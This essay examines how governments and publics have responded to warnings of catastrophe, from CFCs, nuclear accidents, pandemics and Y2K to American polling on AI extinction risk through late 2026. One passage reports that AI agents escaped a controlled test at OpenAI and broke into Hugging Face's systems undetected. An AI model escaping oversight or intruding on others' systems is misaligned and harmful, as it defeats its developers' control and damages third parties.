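Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable, nonflammable gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland concluded that CFCs drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The year before, two other scientists had proposed that chlorine there would destroy ozone for decades. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, recalls that the idea set off a "firestorm" of criticism from scientists and business.

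Manufacturers began to switch anyway. Releases of these gases from American spray cans fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). In March 1978 three federal agencies ordered an end to "non-essential" uses in sprays, with exemptions for products such as some inhalers and insecticides. The United States acted on a theory, seven years before anyone reported a hole in the ozone layer. But it acted where the gases were easy to replace, since a hairspray maker could use another gas or a pump. The agencies put off a decision on refrigerators and air conditioners, which continued to use the gases. Other countries did less. Canada relied on voluntary cuts, and the Netherlands required only a label.

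In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna on protecting the ozone layer. It committed them to research but not to cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later British scientists reported that spring ozone levels over Antarctica were about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed too extraordinary to be true. American and Japanese satellites had missed the drop because their software discarded readings so far below what the models predicted.

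The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 came before proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole. In that treaty the United States and 22 other countries agreed to cut certain CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993). Benedick, the chief American negotiator, says that the treaty rested on unproven theory. Most scientists still considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause. Thirty years of measurements had found no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and at existing emissions the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years. The proof came in March 1988. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, also rejects the conventional story that certain science led to public demand, which then led to a treaty.

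Benedick had a reason to stress foresight, since he had negotiated the Montreal Protocol. The ozone hole surely had some influence too. Satellite images of it appeared in Senate hearings and in presentations to diplomats, and a negotiator who did not yet believe that CFCs had caused the hole could still have been moved by them.

The proof had a much clearer effect. Governments went from halving CFCs to phasing them out, and expanded the treaty's list from 8 chemicals to more than 90. These stronger controls were needed because the models behind the original treaty had underestimated the danger. Chlorine in the stratosphere had reached three parts per billion and was rising. Holding it there would have made the Antarctic loss permanent, and recovery required bringing it back down to two. The warning, with some help from the discovery of a hole that was still unexplained, was enough to bring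 about the aerosol ban and a treaty that halved CFCs, but the phaseout the ozone layer needed came after scientists had found the damage and its cause.

### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events". These are sudden, fairly rare events that harm, or could have harmed, a particular place or group, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Officials therefore cannot keep such an event secret the way they did with the Franck Report. Chatham House, a British research institute, adds that these shocks can change leaders' calculations and let them get past people who would normally block a measure. The opportunity is short because attention moves on and opponents of the change regroup.

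Another political scientist, John Kingdon, explained why many such opportunities come to nothing. In his account, policy changes when people recognize a problem, somebody has a workable solution ready, and the politics are favorable, all at the same time. A "policy window" then opens briefly, and the solution's advocates, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, must be ready to use it. A disaster can make the problem obvious and may improve the politics, but someone must have worked out the solution beforehand.

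The Option Space, a newsletter that studied past crises for lessons about AI, applies this account to ozone. When the hole appeared, the United Nations Environment Programme had already set up a framework for negotiations. The chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and stopped opposing regulation, and the secretary of state, George Shultz, found the science convincing. European producers were less ready to change, and Benedick's team once found an official European Community instruction typed on the letterhead of the French manufacturer Atochem. The Option Space overstates industry's influence when it says that companies successfully lobbied against regulation for the ten years before the hole, because the aerosol ban came in the middle of that period.

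### Three nuclear accidents

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, releasing very little radiation. Four years earlier, experts had estimated the odds of such an accident in the Rasmussen report on reactor safety. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* gives the estimate as between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 per reactor per year of operation, not counting human error. The United States had about 70 reactors in 1979, so the estimate ranged from one accident every three or four years to one every 350, and a regulator could believe the report completely and still not know whether to act.

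After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reformed operator training and emergency planning, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. Other countries revised their training too, and the International Atomic Energy Agency began offering voluntary safety reviews in 1982. But governments signed no treaty. The Option Space attributes the lack of a treaty to the harm staying inside the United States, which could correct the failures by itself.

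Hansen and Tickner show that the building of American reactors was already in decline before Three Mile Island, the accident often blamed for stopping it. By late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned projects, and from 1975 to 1978 they ordered only 11 reactors, largely because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing slowly. The accident probably made a recovery harder.

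The Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and contaminated much of Europe. The Soviet government admitted it only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding treaties, one requiring them to notify other countries of an accident and the other arranging assistance. The Option Space gives much of the credit to the IAEA. The Soviet Union already belonged to it, both sides in the Cold War trusted its experts, and its staff knew how to draft treaties and how reactors worked.

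The speed is less surprising because the conventions required little. A government that signed them had to report an accident promptly, which the Soviet Union had failed to do, but it did not have to close or rebuild any reactors. A convention on reactor safety followed only in 1994, and it left most of the details to each country.

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but internationally it led to only a non-binding action plan. This is probably in part because the conventions adopted after Chernobyl had already closed the most obvious gap in international law. Another likely reason is that most of the damage was in Japan. Some governments did far more at home than any treaty would have required. Germany, for example, decided within months to close all its reactors.

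In 2008, engineers working for the owner of the Fukushima plant calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 meters, far above what the plant's defenses could withstand. The calculation rested on a disputed forecast of where earthquakes might occur, and managers asked for more study instead of building a wall. Japanese courts later acquitted the executives of negligence, finding that the executives had lacked firm enough grounds to expect such a wave. That reasoning may be right in criminal law, but it is harder to defend in engineering, because the managers did not need to think the wave likely to see that backup generators should be on higher ground.

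### Pandemics before and after 2020

Before COVID-19, governments could learn from both past outbreaks and forecasts. They contained SARS, a respiratory disease, within four months in 2003, and two years later they strengthened the international rules on reporting outbreaks. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to more calls for preparation but no new binding agreement.

Some governments received warnings from their own pandemic exercises. In 2016 British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. In 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which a new influenza virus from China killed 586,000 Americans while agencies argued over who was in charge. That October, Johns Hopkins University and its partners held Event 201, a rehearsal for a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus. The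 participants almost certainly believed a pandemic was possible, but the exercises led to few of the purchases and reforms they had shown to be necessary.

These exercises look especially damning in hindsight, but anyone who now collects only the warnings will miss the reassurance officials could have found elsewhere. In the same month as Event 201, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and the United Kingdom the two best-prepared countries in the world.

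COVID-19 officially killed more than 7 million people, and Chatham House cites estimates of between 19 and 36 million excess deaths. Members of the World Health Organization agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty and adopted one in 2025. The Option Space calls it the first binding global treaty devoted to pandemic preparedness, but notes that it has no direct means of enforcement, does not include the United States and leaves disputes over sharing pathogens unresolved. Chatham House is harsher, saying the pandemic produced few if any lasting international mechanisms for similar threats.

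COVID-19 killed millions, but the international agreement that followed took longer and was more contested than the one after Chernobyl. This was partly because the pandemic treaty included larger commitments, such as sharing scarce vaccines. Governments also disagreed about where the virus had come from, while the source of the Chernobyl fallout was known.

### Five conditions for an agreement

From these cases The Option Space derives five conditions that make an international agreement after a crisis more likely:

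- A capable institution already exists, as the IAEA did in 1986.
- The cause of the harm is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- The main governments' political interests are aligned.
- A technical or political solution is ready.

Chatham House drew up a similar list from the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack, and COVID-19. The financial crisis hit all major economies at once, through a mechanism that regulators understood, and central banks and finance ministries already had ways to work together. New American banking law and stricter international capital rules followed. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries in a day and cost the British health service £92 million. Britain reorganized its response to cyberattacks, but no international body had the authority to do the same, and little changed internationally.

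The five conditions are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. The Option Space chose cases that were well documented, often cited in debates about AI, and varied in how much cooperation followed. That variation is a strength, because successes alone could not show what made the difference. But five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and the study has only about half a dozen crises, so many other lists of conditions would fit them equally well. The Option Space also judged whether each condition held after the outcome was known, which makes it easy to find political alignment wherever there was a treaty.

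Ozone does not fit the list well, because if Benedick is right, governments agreed on the treaty in September 1987, before the cause of the ozone hole was clear. The Option Space also mentions the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, which governments negotiated before any major disaster, so a treaty does not strictly require a crisis either. The paper describes its findings, fairly, as a rough map rather than a predictive model.

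### Expensive precautions and a famine that never came

In all the cases so far, the danger proved real. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new influenza virus, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country and set aside $135 million for vaccine. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people were vaccinated before the program ended, and some died as a result.

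Hansen and Tickner, who tell this story in detail, doubt that the decision was a mistake given what officials knew. A rough calculation supports them. The influenza pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 7%. This calculation leaves out the harm from the vaccine, however. Ford could also have had the vaccine made and stored until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, as one adviser had suggested. Others thought distribution would then take too long, and the committee never openly debated the idea.

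Fixing the Year 2000 problem was a much larger precaution. Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would have treated the year 2000 as 1900. The US Department of Commerce estimated that US repairs would cost about $100 billion, and the consulting firm Gartner put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. Very little went wrong when the year 2000 began.

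Skeptics of the spending on the Year 2000 bug point out that countries such as Italy and South Korea spent far less and did not suffer noticeably more. Defenders reply that those countries had fewer old, custom-built systems, could use software that American suppliers had already corrected, and were able to repair minor faults afterward. There is direct evidence that the fault was real. When programmers set the clocks forward on test systems, some failed. At a hospital in Sheffield, a computer that had not been properly fixed miscalculated the risk of Down syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Probably the repairs to banks, hospitals and power companies were worth making and much of the remaining money bought little, a difference that is lost when people argue only about the total.

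Whether or not they spent the right amount, businesses and governments paid for Y2K repairs without a previous disaster to frighten them. The Y2K warning had advantages that few others have. The exact date was known, and nobody disputed how the fault worked. A company that repaired its own computers also kept most of the benefit, whereas a government that phases out CFCs protects everyone else's ozone as much as its own.

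The biologist Paul Ehrlich gave a much less accurate warning. He predicted at the start of *The Population Bomb* (1968) that "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" in the 1970s. That decade had terrible famines, including one in Bangladesh in 1974, but none on this scale. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and there is now more food per person.

Ehrlich's warning was not what prevented the famine he predicted. India and Pakistan had started planting high-yield wheat in the mid-1960s, before his book came out, and harvests grew very quickly. People did listen to him. The book sold millions of copies, and according to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, he later became one of the chief organizers of the campaign to publicize nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block the sun and ruin harvests. He evidently kept his audience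 after his forecast failed. Acting on fears like his could also do serious harm. Between 1975 and 1977, Indian officials sterilized millions of people, many of them under pressure or by force. Ehrlich's book did not cause this, since India had been trying to lower its birth rate since the 1950s, but a forecast of mass starvation can seem to justify such measures.

Palladium places Ehrlich in a long series of failed predictions of doom and suggests that people may have a spiritual need for such predictions. Its list of failures includes pollution, but it also notes that most wealthy countries made industry install cleaner technology in the 1970s, so that warning may have been right and heeded. A list of failed prophecies can mislead as badly as a list of ignored ones if it doesn't separate harms that were never going to happen from harms that people prevented.

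### Counting the false alarms

Hansen and Tickner tried to make this separation for the European Environment Agency. The agency's first volume on early warnings had covered only real dangers that governments had neglected. Its editors had asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts, and found 88 alleged cases of overregulation. They judged only four to be genuine: the swine flu program, a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American restrictions on irradiating food, and extra planting of corn in 1971 against a blight that did much less damage than expected.

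By Hansen and Tickner's own classification, 28 of the other 84 were real dangers and 32 were still undecided. Governments had never regulated another 11. In 7 cases the critics had looked at too narrow a range of risks, and in 6, reducing one risk could increase another.

Four in 88 is therefore a poor estimate of how often warnings are wrong. Among only the real and false cases, 4 in 32 were false, or about 13%. If half of the undecided cases eventually proved harmless, the share would be 20 in 64, or 31%. Hansen and Tickner also set a demanding test, since they called a precaution unnecessary only if there was high scientific confidence that the suspected risk did not exist.

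The study's definition also leaves out some of the clearest false alarms. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was wrong, and it led some British parents to leave their children unvaccinated. The definition excludes this case because no government restricted the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but a person deciding whether to believe the next warning needs to know about such cases.

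Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen and colleagues labeled many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated harm. In some cases, he says, they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as measurements, or an ambiguous statistical association as proof of causation. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but stand by their main finding.

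How Hansen and Tickner found their 88 cases matters even more than how they classified them. Most came from a handful of books, several of them by critics of regulation. The review is good evidence that those critics were careless, since their lists of exaggerated fears included ozone depletion and global warming. But it cannot show that false alarms are rare among warnings in general, or "few and far between" compared with neglected dangers, as Hansen and Tickner conclude, because nobody drew a fair sample of either.

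Allan Mazur, a social scientist, used a better sample of 31 public controversies about technology from 1948 to 1971. The researcher Edward Lawless had listed them in the 1970s, before it was known whether many of the warnings were right. Decades later, Mazur asked which alarms had been justified. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he found that 18 were valid and 13, or 42%, were not. The sample is still small, and it leaves out warnings that never became public controversies.

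Mazur compared the true warnings with the false ones. The true ones came more often from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution, and less often from government agents or campaign groups. They were also more likely to appear when other health scares were not already in the news. The amount of press coverage was no guide to which warnings were true. These are tendencies in a few dozen cases, and Mazur gives an important exception. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT, wrote as a journalist and citizen outside any research institution, soon after other scares.

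### Portraits of ignored experts

*Warnings* (2017), by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, is the best-known account of experts whom people wrongly ignored. Clarke, a former White House official, had warned about al-Qaeda before the September 2001 attacks. According to a review in Shelf Awareness (2017), the book describes seven correct predictions that went unheeded, including repeated warnings to American regulators about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. Clarke and Eddy call such experts Cassandras, after the Trojan princess whose true prophecies nobody believed.

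In an interview with Big Think, Clarke names four factors that decide whether a warning fails: the person giving it, the issue, the people who hear it and the critics who attack it. Clarke and Eddy turn these into a "Cassandra Coefficient", which they apply to people now warning of dangers such as rising seas and powerful AI. The four factors are a useful reminder that a warning can fail for reasons unrelated to the evidence. For example, an expert may be abrasive, or the event may seem too absurd to take seriously.

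But the traits shared by experts whose correct warnings were ignored can help identify the next such expert only if people who are wrong have those traits less often. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 people giving warnings are right. If 80% of those who are right are stubborn and confident in their data, and so are 60% of the 900 who are wrong, then 620 people fit the description and only 80 of them are right. Fitting it raises the chance that someone is right from 10% to about 13%. Clarke and Eddy studied seven correct predictions and no wrong ones, so they could not estimate how often people who are wrong have these traits.

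Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) makes a related complaint. It rates Clarke and Eddy as above average at choosing which warnings to investigate, but is not convinced that they explained how they did it. If they didn't, readers can't copy the method, and the choices may owe more to the two men's experience than to the coefficient. Warwick, who reviewed the book much more favorably, writes that its Cassandras "have been anything but ignored", although some needed decades to get a hearing.

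Being right once is also weaker evidence of foresight than Clarke and Eddy's portraits suggest. Their chapter on the financial crisis features Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst who correctly warned in 2007 that Citigroup was in trouble. In 2010 she predicted a wave of large defaults on the bonds of American cities and states. This time investors listened, and many sold their bonds, but the predicted wave of defaults did not happen.

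## How the public has responded to warnings about AI

The investors who listened to Whitney could see within a few years that her forecast had failed. People who hear that AI may cause human extinction cannot check the warning against an outcome, because the catastrophe has not happened and may never happen. Large numbers of Americans still tell pollsters that they take the warning seriously, which suggests that people can believe a warning before a disaster occurs. Few of them, however, treat AI as one of their main political concerns.

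These warnings reached a wide audience in 2023. That May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He told *The New York Times* that a part of him regretted his life's work. But he consoled himself that somebody else would have done it, and after winning a Nobel Prize in 2024 he said he would do the same again in the same circumstances. Einstein had defended his decision to encourage American research on the atomic bomb in much the same way, but he did so after the bomb had destroyed two cities, while the harm Hinton feared had not yet happened.

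Later that month the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, as did hundreds of other researchers and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters that July, 70% agreed with the sentence (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). It was easy to agree with because it does not name any measure or the sacrifices it would require.

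### Polls before September 2026

In April 2023, 19% of 20,810 American adults told YouGov they were very concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 27% were somewhat concerned (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). An earlier question in the same poll had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened people. A few days later, YouGov therefore polled 1,000 adult citizens without that earlier question and let them answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was still 46%.

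More people were concerned about nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%) than about AI, while 25% were concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. YouGov had first asked about human extinction in general, without naming a cause, and 43% were concerned, slightly fewer than were later concerned about AI alone. Extinction by AI is only one kind of extinction, so more people should have been concerned about extinction in general. Naming a danger evidently makes people worry about it, at least while they are answering.

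Americans appeared less alarmed that month when asked how likely extinction was. Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 adults and estimated that 9% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. About 72% worried little or not at all about AI.

Concern about extinction then fell. When YouGov asked 1,989 adults its question in November 2023, 43% were concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024. Concern later recovered, but unevenly. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

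Pew Research Center has the best record of change over time because it has asked every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that the share who were more concerned jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. It was 52% again in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. Although the overall share has been steady since 2023, concern has risen from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fallen from 59% to 49% among Republicans.

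Liberals and conservatives had heard much the same warnings, so the warnings alone can't explain why their views diverged. A likely reason is that President Trump backs fast AI development and people take cues from politicians they trust or distrust. These polls can't confirm that, but they show that the split began before the events of September.

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults in October 2025 how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". Asked whether AI will destroy humanity, 20% chose very likely and 34% somewhat likely, or 53% combined (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). The question listed no "not sure" answer, so people who had never thought about it had to pick a side or skip it.

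Some of the other answers are hard to reconcile. In the same list, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intelligent for humans to control, so at least 24% said both. Only 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 6% thought AI would probably destroy humanity without calling its effect mostly negative. Many respondents were probably expressing general unease about AI rather than making a considered forecast.

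Seven months later, Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The samples and questions were different from those in October, so the results don't show that the fear had halved. Small changes in wording can matter a good deal. When YouGov asked early in 2026 whether "a technology" would end the human race, 41% were concerned. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, half of Americans thought significant harm to humanity was very likely if companies develop advanced AI without proper safeguards. A person could give that answer and still expect the safeguards to be in place in time.

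### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". He said that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend), publicly agreed and put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10%. Hubinger was talking about future systems, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter noted that he judged current models to be low-risk.

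Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that people viewed Coxon's posts more than 100 million times within three days. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times describes parents questioning their congressman about AI at a school hockey game and a Miami minister getting questions about it from his Bible study group. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, sold more copies that Wednesday than he usually did in a week.

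Critics have often dismissed such warnings as marketing. In Ghaffary's two versions of the charge, executives may want to make their products sound powerful and themselves look like the best people to control them, or they may want regulation that suits large companies. Either motive is a reason to discount a chief executive's warning somewhat. The charge fits Coxon less well, since he was leaving the business and telling people that his employers were reckless.

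Some allies of the Trump administration and the industry theorized instead that nonprofit groups had worked with Coxon on his exit to win the regulations the groups wanted. Coxon answered that he had consulted other people who had left AI companies but made the decision himself. Help from a campaign group might explain why so many people saw the posts, but it would not affect whether Hubinger's 10% was a good estimate.

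### Why this warning spread

Soares, who had been giving the same warning as Coxon for years, said, "The message never broke containment until now." Coxon had given up a job, and people tend to trust speakers who act against their own interest, though the effect on attitudes was small in the experiments on confession. But Hinton had also left his employer, and he was far better known. Several safety researchers had resigned from AI companies in the months before Coxon without causing a similar response, so a resignation was not enough by itself.

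Support from colleagues made Coxon harder to dismiss as one disgruntled employee. In late July more than 1,000 people at the major AI companies had signed a petition for a way to slow development, and several of his former colleagues backed him at once. These people were hardly independent witnesses, but they showed that the fear he described was common inside the companies. The chief executives who signed the 2023 statement had also shown that the fear existed there, but they went on building more powerful models, which gave the public a reason to doubt that they meant it.

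In July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a controlled test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first. The harm was tiny compared with extinction, but people who heard that AI might escape human control no longer had to imagine the first step. A vice president at the security firm Quest Software said that the break-in and the Anthropic posts together had changed his customers' thinking, and that they were now preparing for attacks they used to assume would never come.

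People can find a near miss alarming or reassuring, and Coxon may have led them to see this one as alarming. That is a guess, but it fits the timing, since news of the break-in was out before his posts and had not caused a comparable panic.

Discontent with AI had also been growing for other reasons, including data centers, surveillance cameras and jobs. The filmmaker Daniel Roher released a documentary about the dangers of AI in March, but it had less impact than he had expected. Six months later, in September, friends and relatives started calling him to ask about the risks. The July incident and the general discontent probably best explain why 2026 differed from 2023, and the resignation probably best explains why the alarm came in September rather than August. Luck must also have played some part, since Coxon said that nobody had expected the posts to spread as they did.

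### What the September polls measured

From September 13 to 15, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico how great a risk AI posed to humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added these together and reported that 63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes that statement. The sum is correct, but it combines people who are almost certain AI will destroy humanity with people who see a moderate risk, which might well describe someone who thinks the chance is 5%.

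CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a CBS/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, most worried that AI would harm people on its own, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

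Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 73% of respondents were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Like CBS, Quinnipiac found more concern about people than about machines. Asked to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves.

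The headline figures on AI and extinction measure different attitudes, so their rise from 46% to 73% does not show that fear of extinction is climbing steeply. In 2023, 46% were concerned about extinction, and in 2025, 53% thought it likely. In September 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 73% were concerned about a potential threat. The 27% that Jain reported in the summer of 2026 does not fit a steady rise either.

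Only a poll question asked in the same words before and after September 8 can show whether Coxon's warning changed minds. Quinnipiac and Reuters/Ipsos each asked one. In March, 55% of the 1,397 adults Quinnipiac polled said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). In September, 53% said so. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. Each of those polls has a margin of error of about three points, which makes the margin for the difference between them about four, so the rise could be chance.

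Neither question is about extinction, and opinion on that may have moved more. Still, the episode's known effects are mostly on attention, such as book sales, page views and phone calls to congressmen. Many people seem to have been uneasy about AI already, and Coxon's resignation gave them a reason to talk about it.

### A talk at Harvard

A small study from March 2026 looked more closely at people hearing the warning. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on his book. Greg Kestin, of the university's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections. One was that language models learn from human writing and so may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions.

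About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching anonymous surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The change in the median makes the talk look more persuasive than it was. People answered by choosing one of seven ranges, and the median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

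Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to weigh the objections. The experts may also have heard the arguments before, in which case the talk gave them no reason to change their minds.

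This audience was far from typical. Its members had chosen to attend an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed with the 2023 statement before Soares began, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Researchers asked AI specialists a similar question about extinction in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, and the median answer was 5%. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unconvinced.

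The study also had no control group. A second audience could have taken the same survey before and after a talk on another subject. Comparing the two audiences would have shown how much of the change came from the argument and how much from sitting in a room where everyone was discussing extinction. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the possible social pressure, but not that one of them was measuring his own persuasiveness. Despite these limitations, the result fits the 2026 polls. Some people will raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe after an hour of argument, with no disaster to prompt them. Nobody measured whether the estimates were still higher a month later.

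### What people did about it

Americans who fear AI go on using it. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 58% had used a chatbot, and 85% of those users found chatbots helpful. Even a terrified user has little reason to stop, because one person giving up a chatbot does not make extinction any less likely, so continued use does not prove that the fear is insincere. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

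The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told a reporter that he worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

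People like Theusch can vote, and the gap between belief and action is widest there. In the summer poll that Jain reported, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. The headline's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Voters could name only two issues, and someone who cannot pay the rent may choose prices and health care but still care about extinction. But a politician who reads the poll learns that few votes depend on AI.

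People were more willing to act against harms they could already see. In the spring, 65% opposed building an AI data center in their own community, citing mainly electricity costs, water use and noise. Job losses were also more prominent than extinction. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier.

Support for slowing AI down is broad, but support for stopping it depends on how pollsters define stopping. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing development would be good and 13% said it would be bad. Politico found 48% in favor of a pause and 31% against. CBS found very few who wanted to stop AI completely, yet 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", and another 47% preferred to slow down. These results are more consistent than they seem, because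 a halt that lasts only until a system's safety has been checked is much closer to a delay than to a ban.

Most of these questions involved no trade-off. An exception was Quinnipiac's, in which 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development". Competition with China makes the choice between safety and speed harder. Most people in the CBS poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China does, but 73% of those in the Reuters/Ipsos poll put safe development above staying ahead of the rest of the world. Many Americans seem to want AI to slow down without China catching up, which may not be possible unless China slows down too.

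Politicians responded to Coxon within days. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, called for a special session of Congress, and Greg Casar, a Democrat, called the situation an emergency. That month Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race. The House was in recess until November, and Reuters reported that little federal action had followed by September 20. OpenAI said it had recently paused some internal training for safety reasons, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favor of a slowdown.

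In the midterm elections of November 3, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The result is hard to treat as a verdict on AI. Data centers were prominent in some major races, according to the Los Angeles Times, but worries about AI crossed party lines, and few Americans thought either party was better at handling it. Any law to slow AI down would still need Trump's signature. In the October poll, 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI. Many of them would have disapproved of his handling of almost any issue, but the result still gives him some reason to compromise.

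### The forecasters' record

The public can check older predictions about AI's progress against what happened, which it cannot do with a warning of extinction. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached this level more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on other questions, also underestimated how fast AI would improve on such tests.

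These missed forecasts favor the people who warned that powerful AI was coming soon over those who told the public to relax. But they cover only mathematics, and a fair comparison would also count any predictions of rapid progress that failed.

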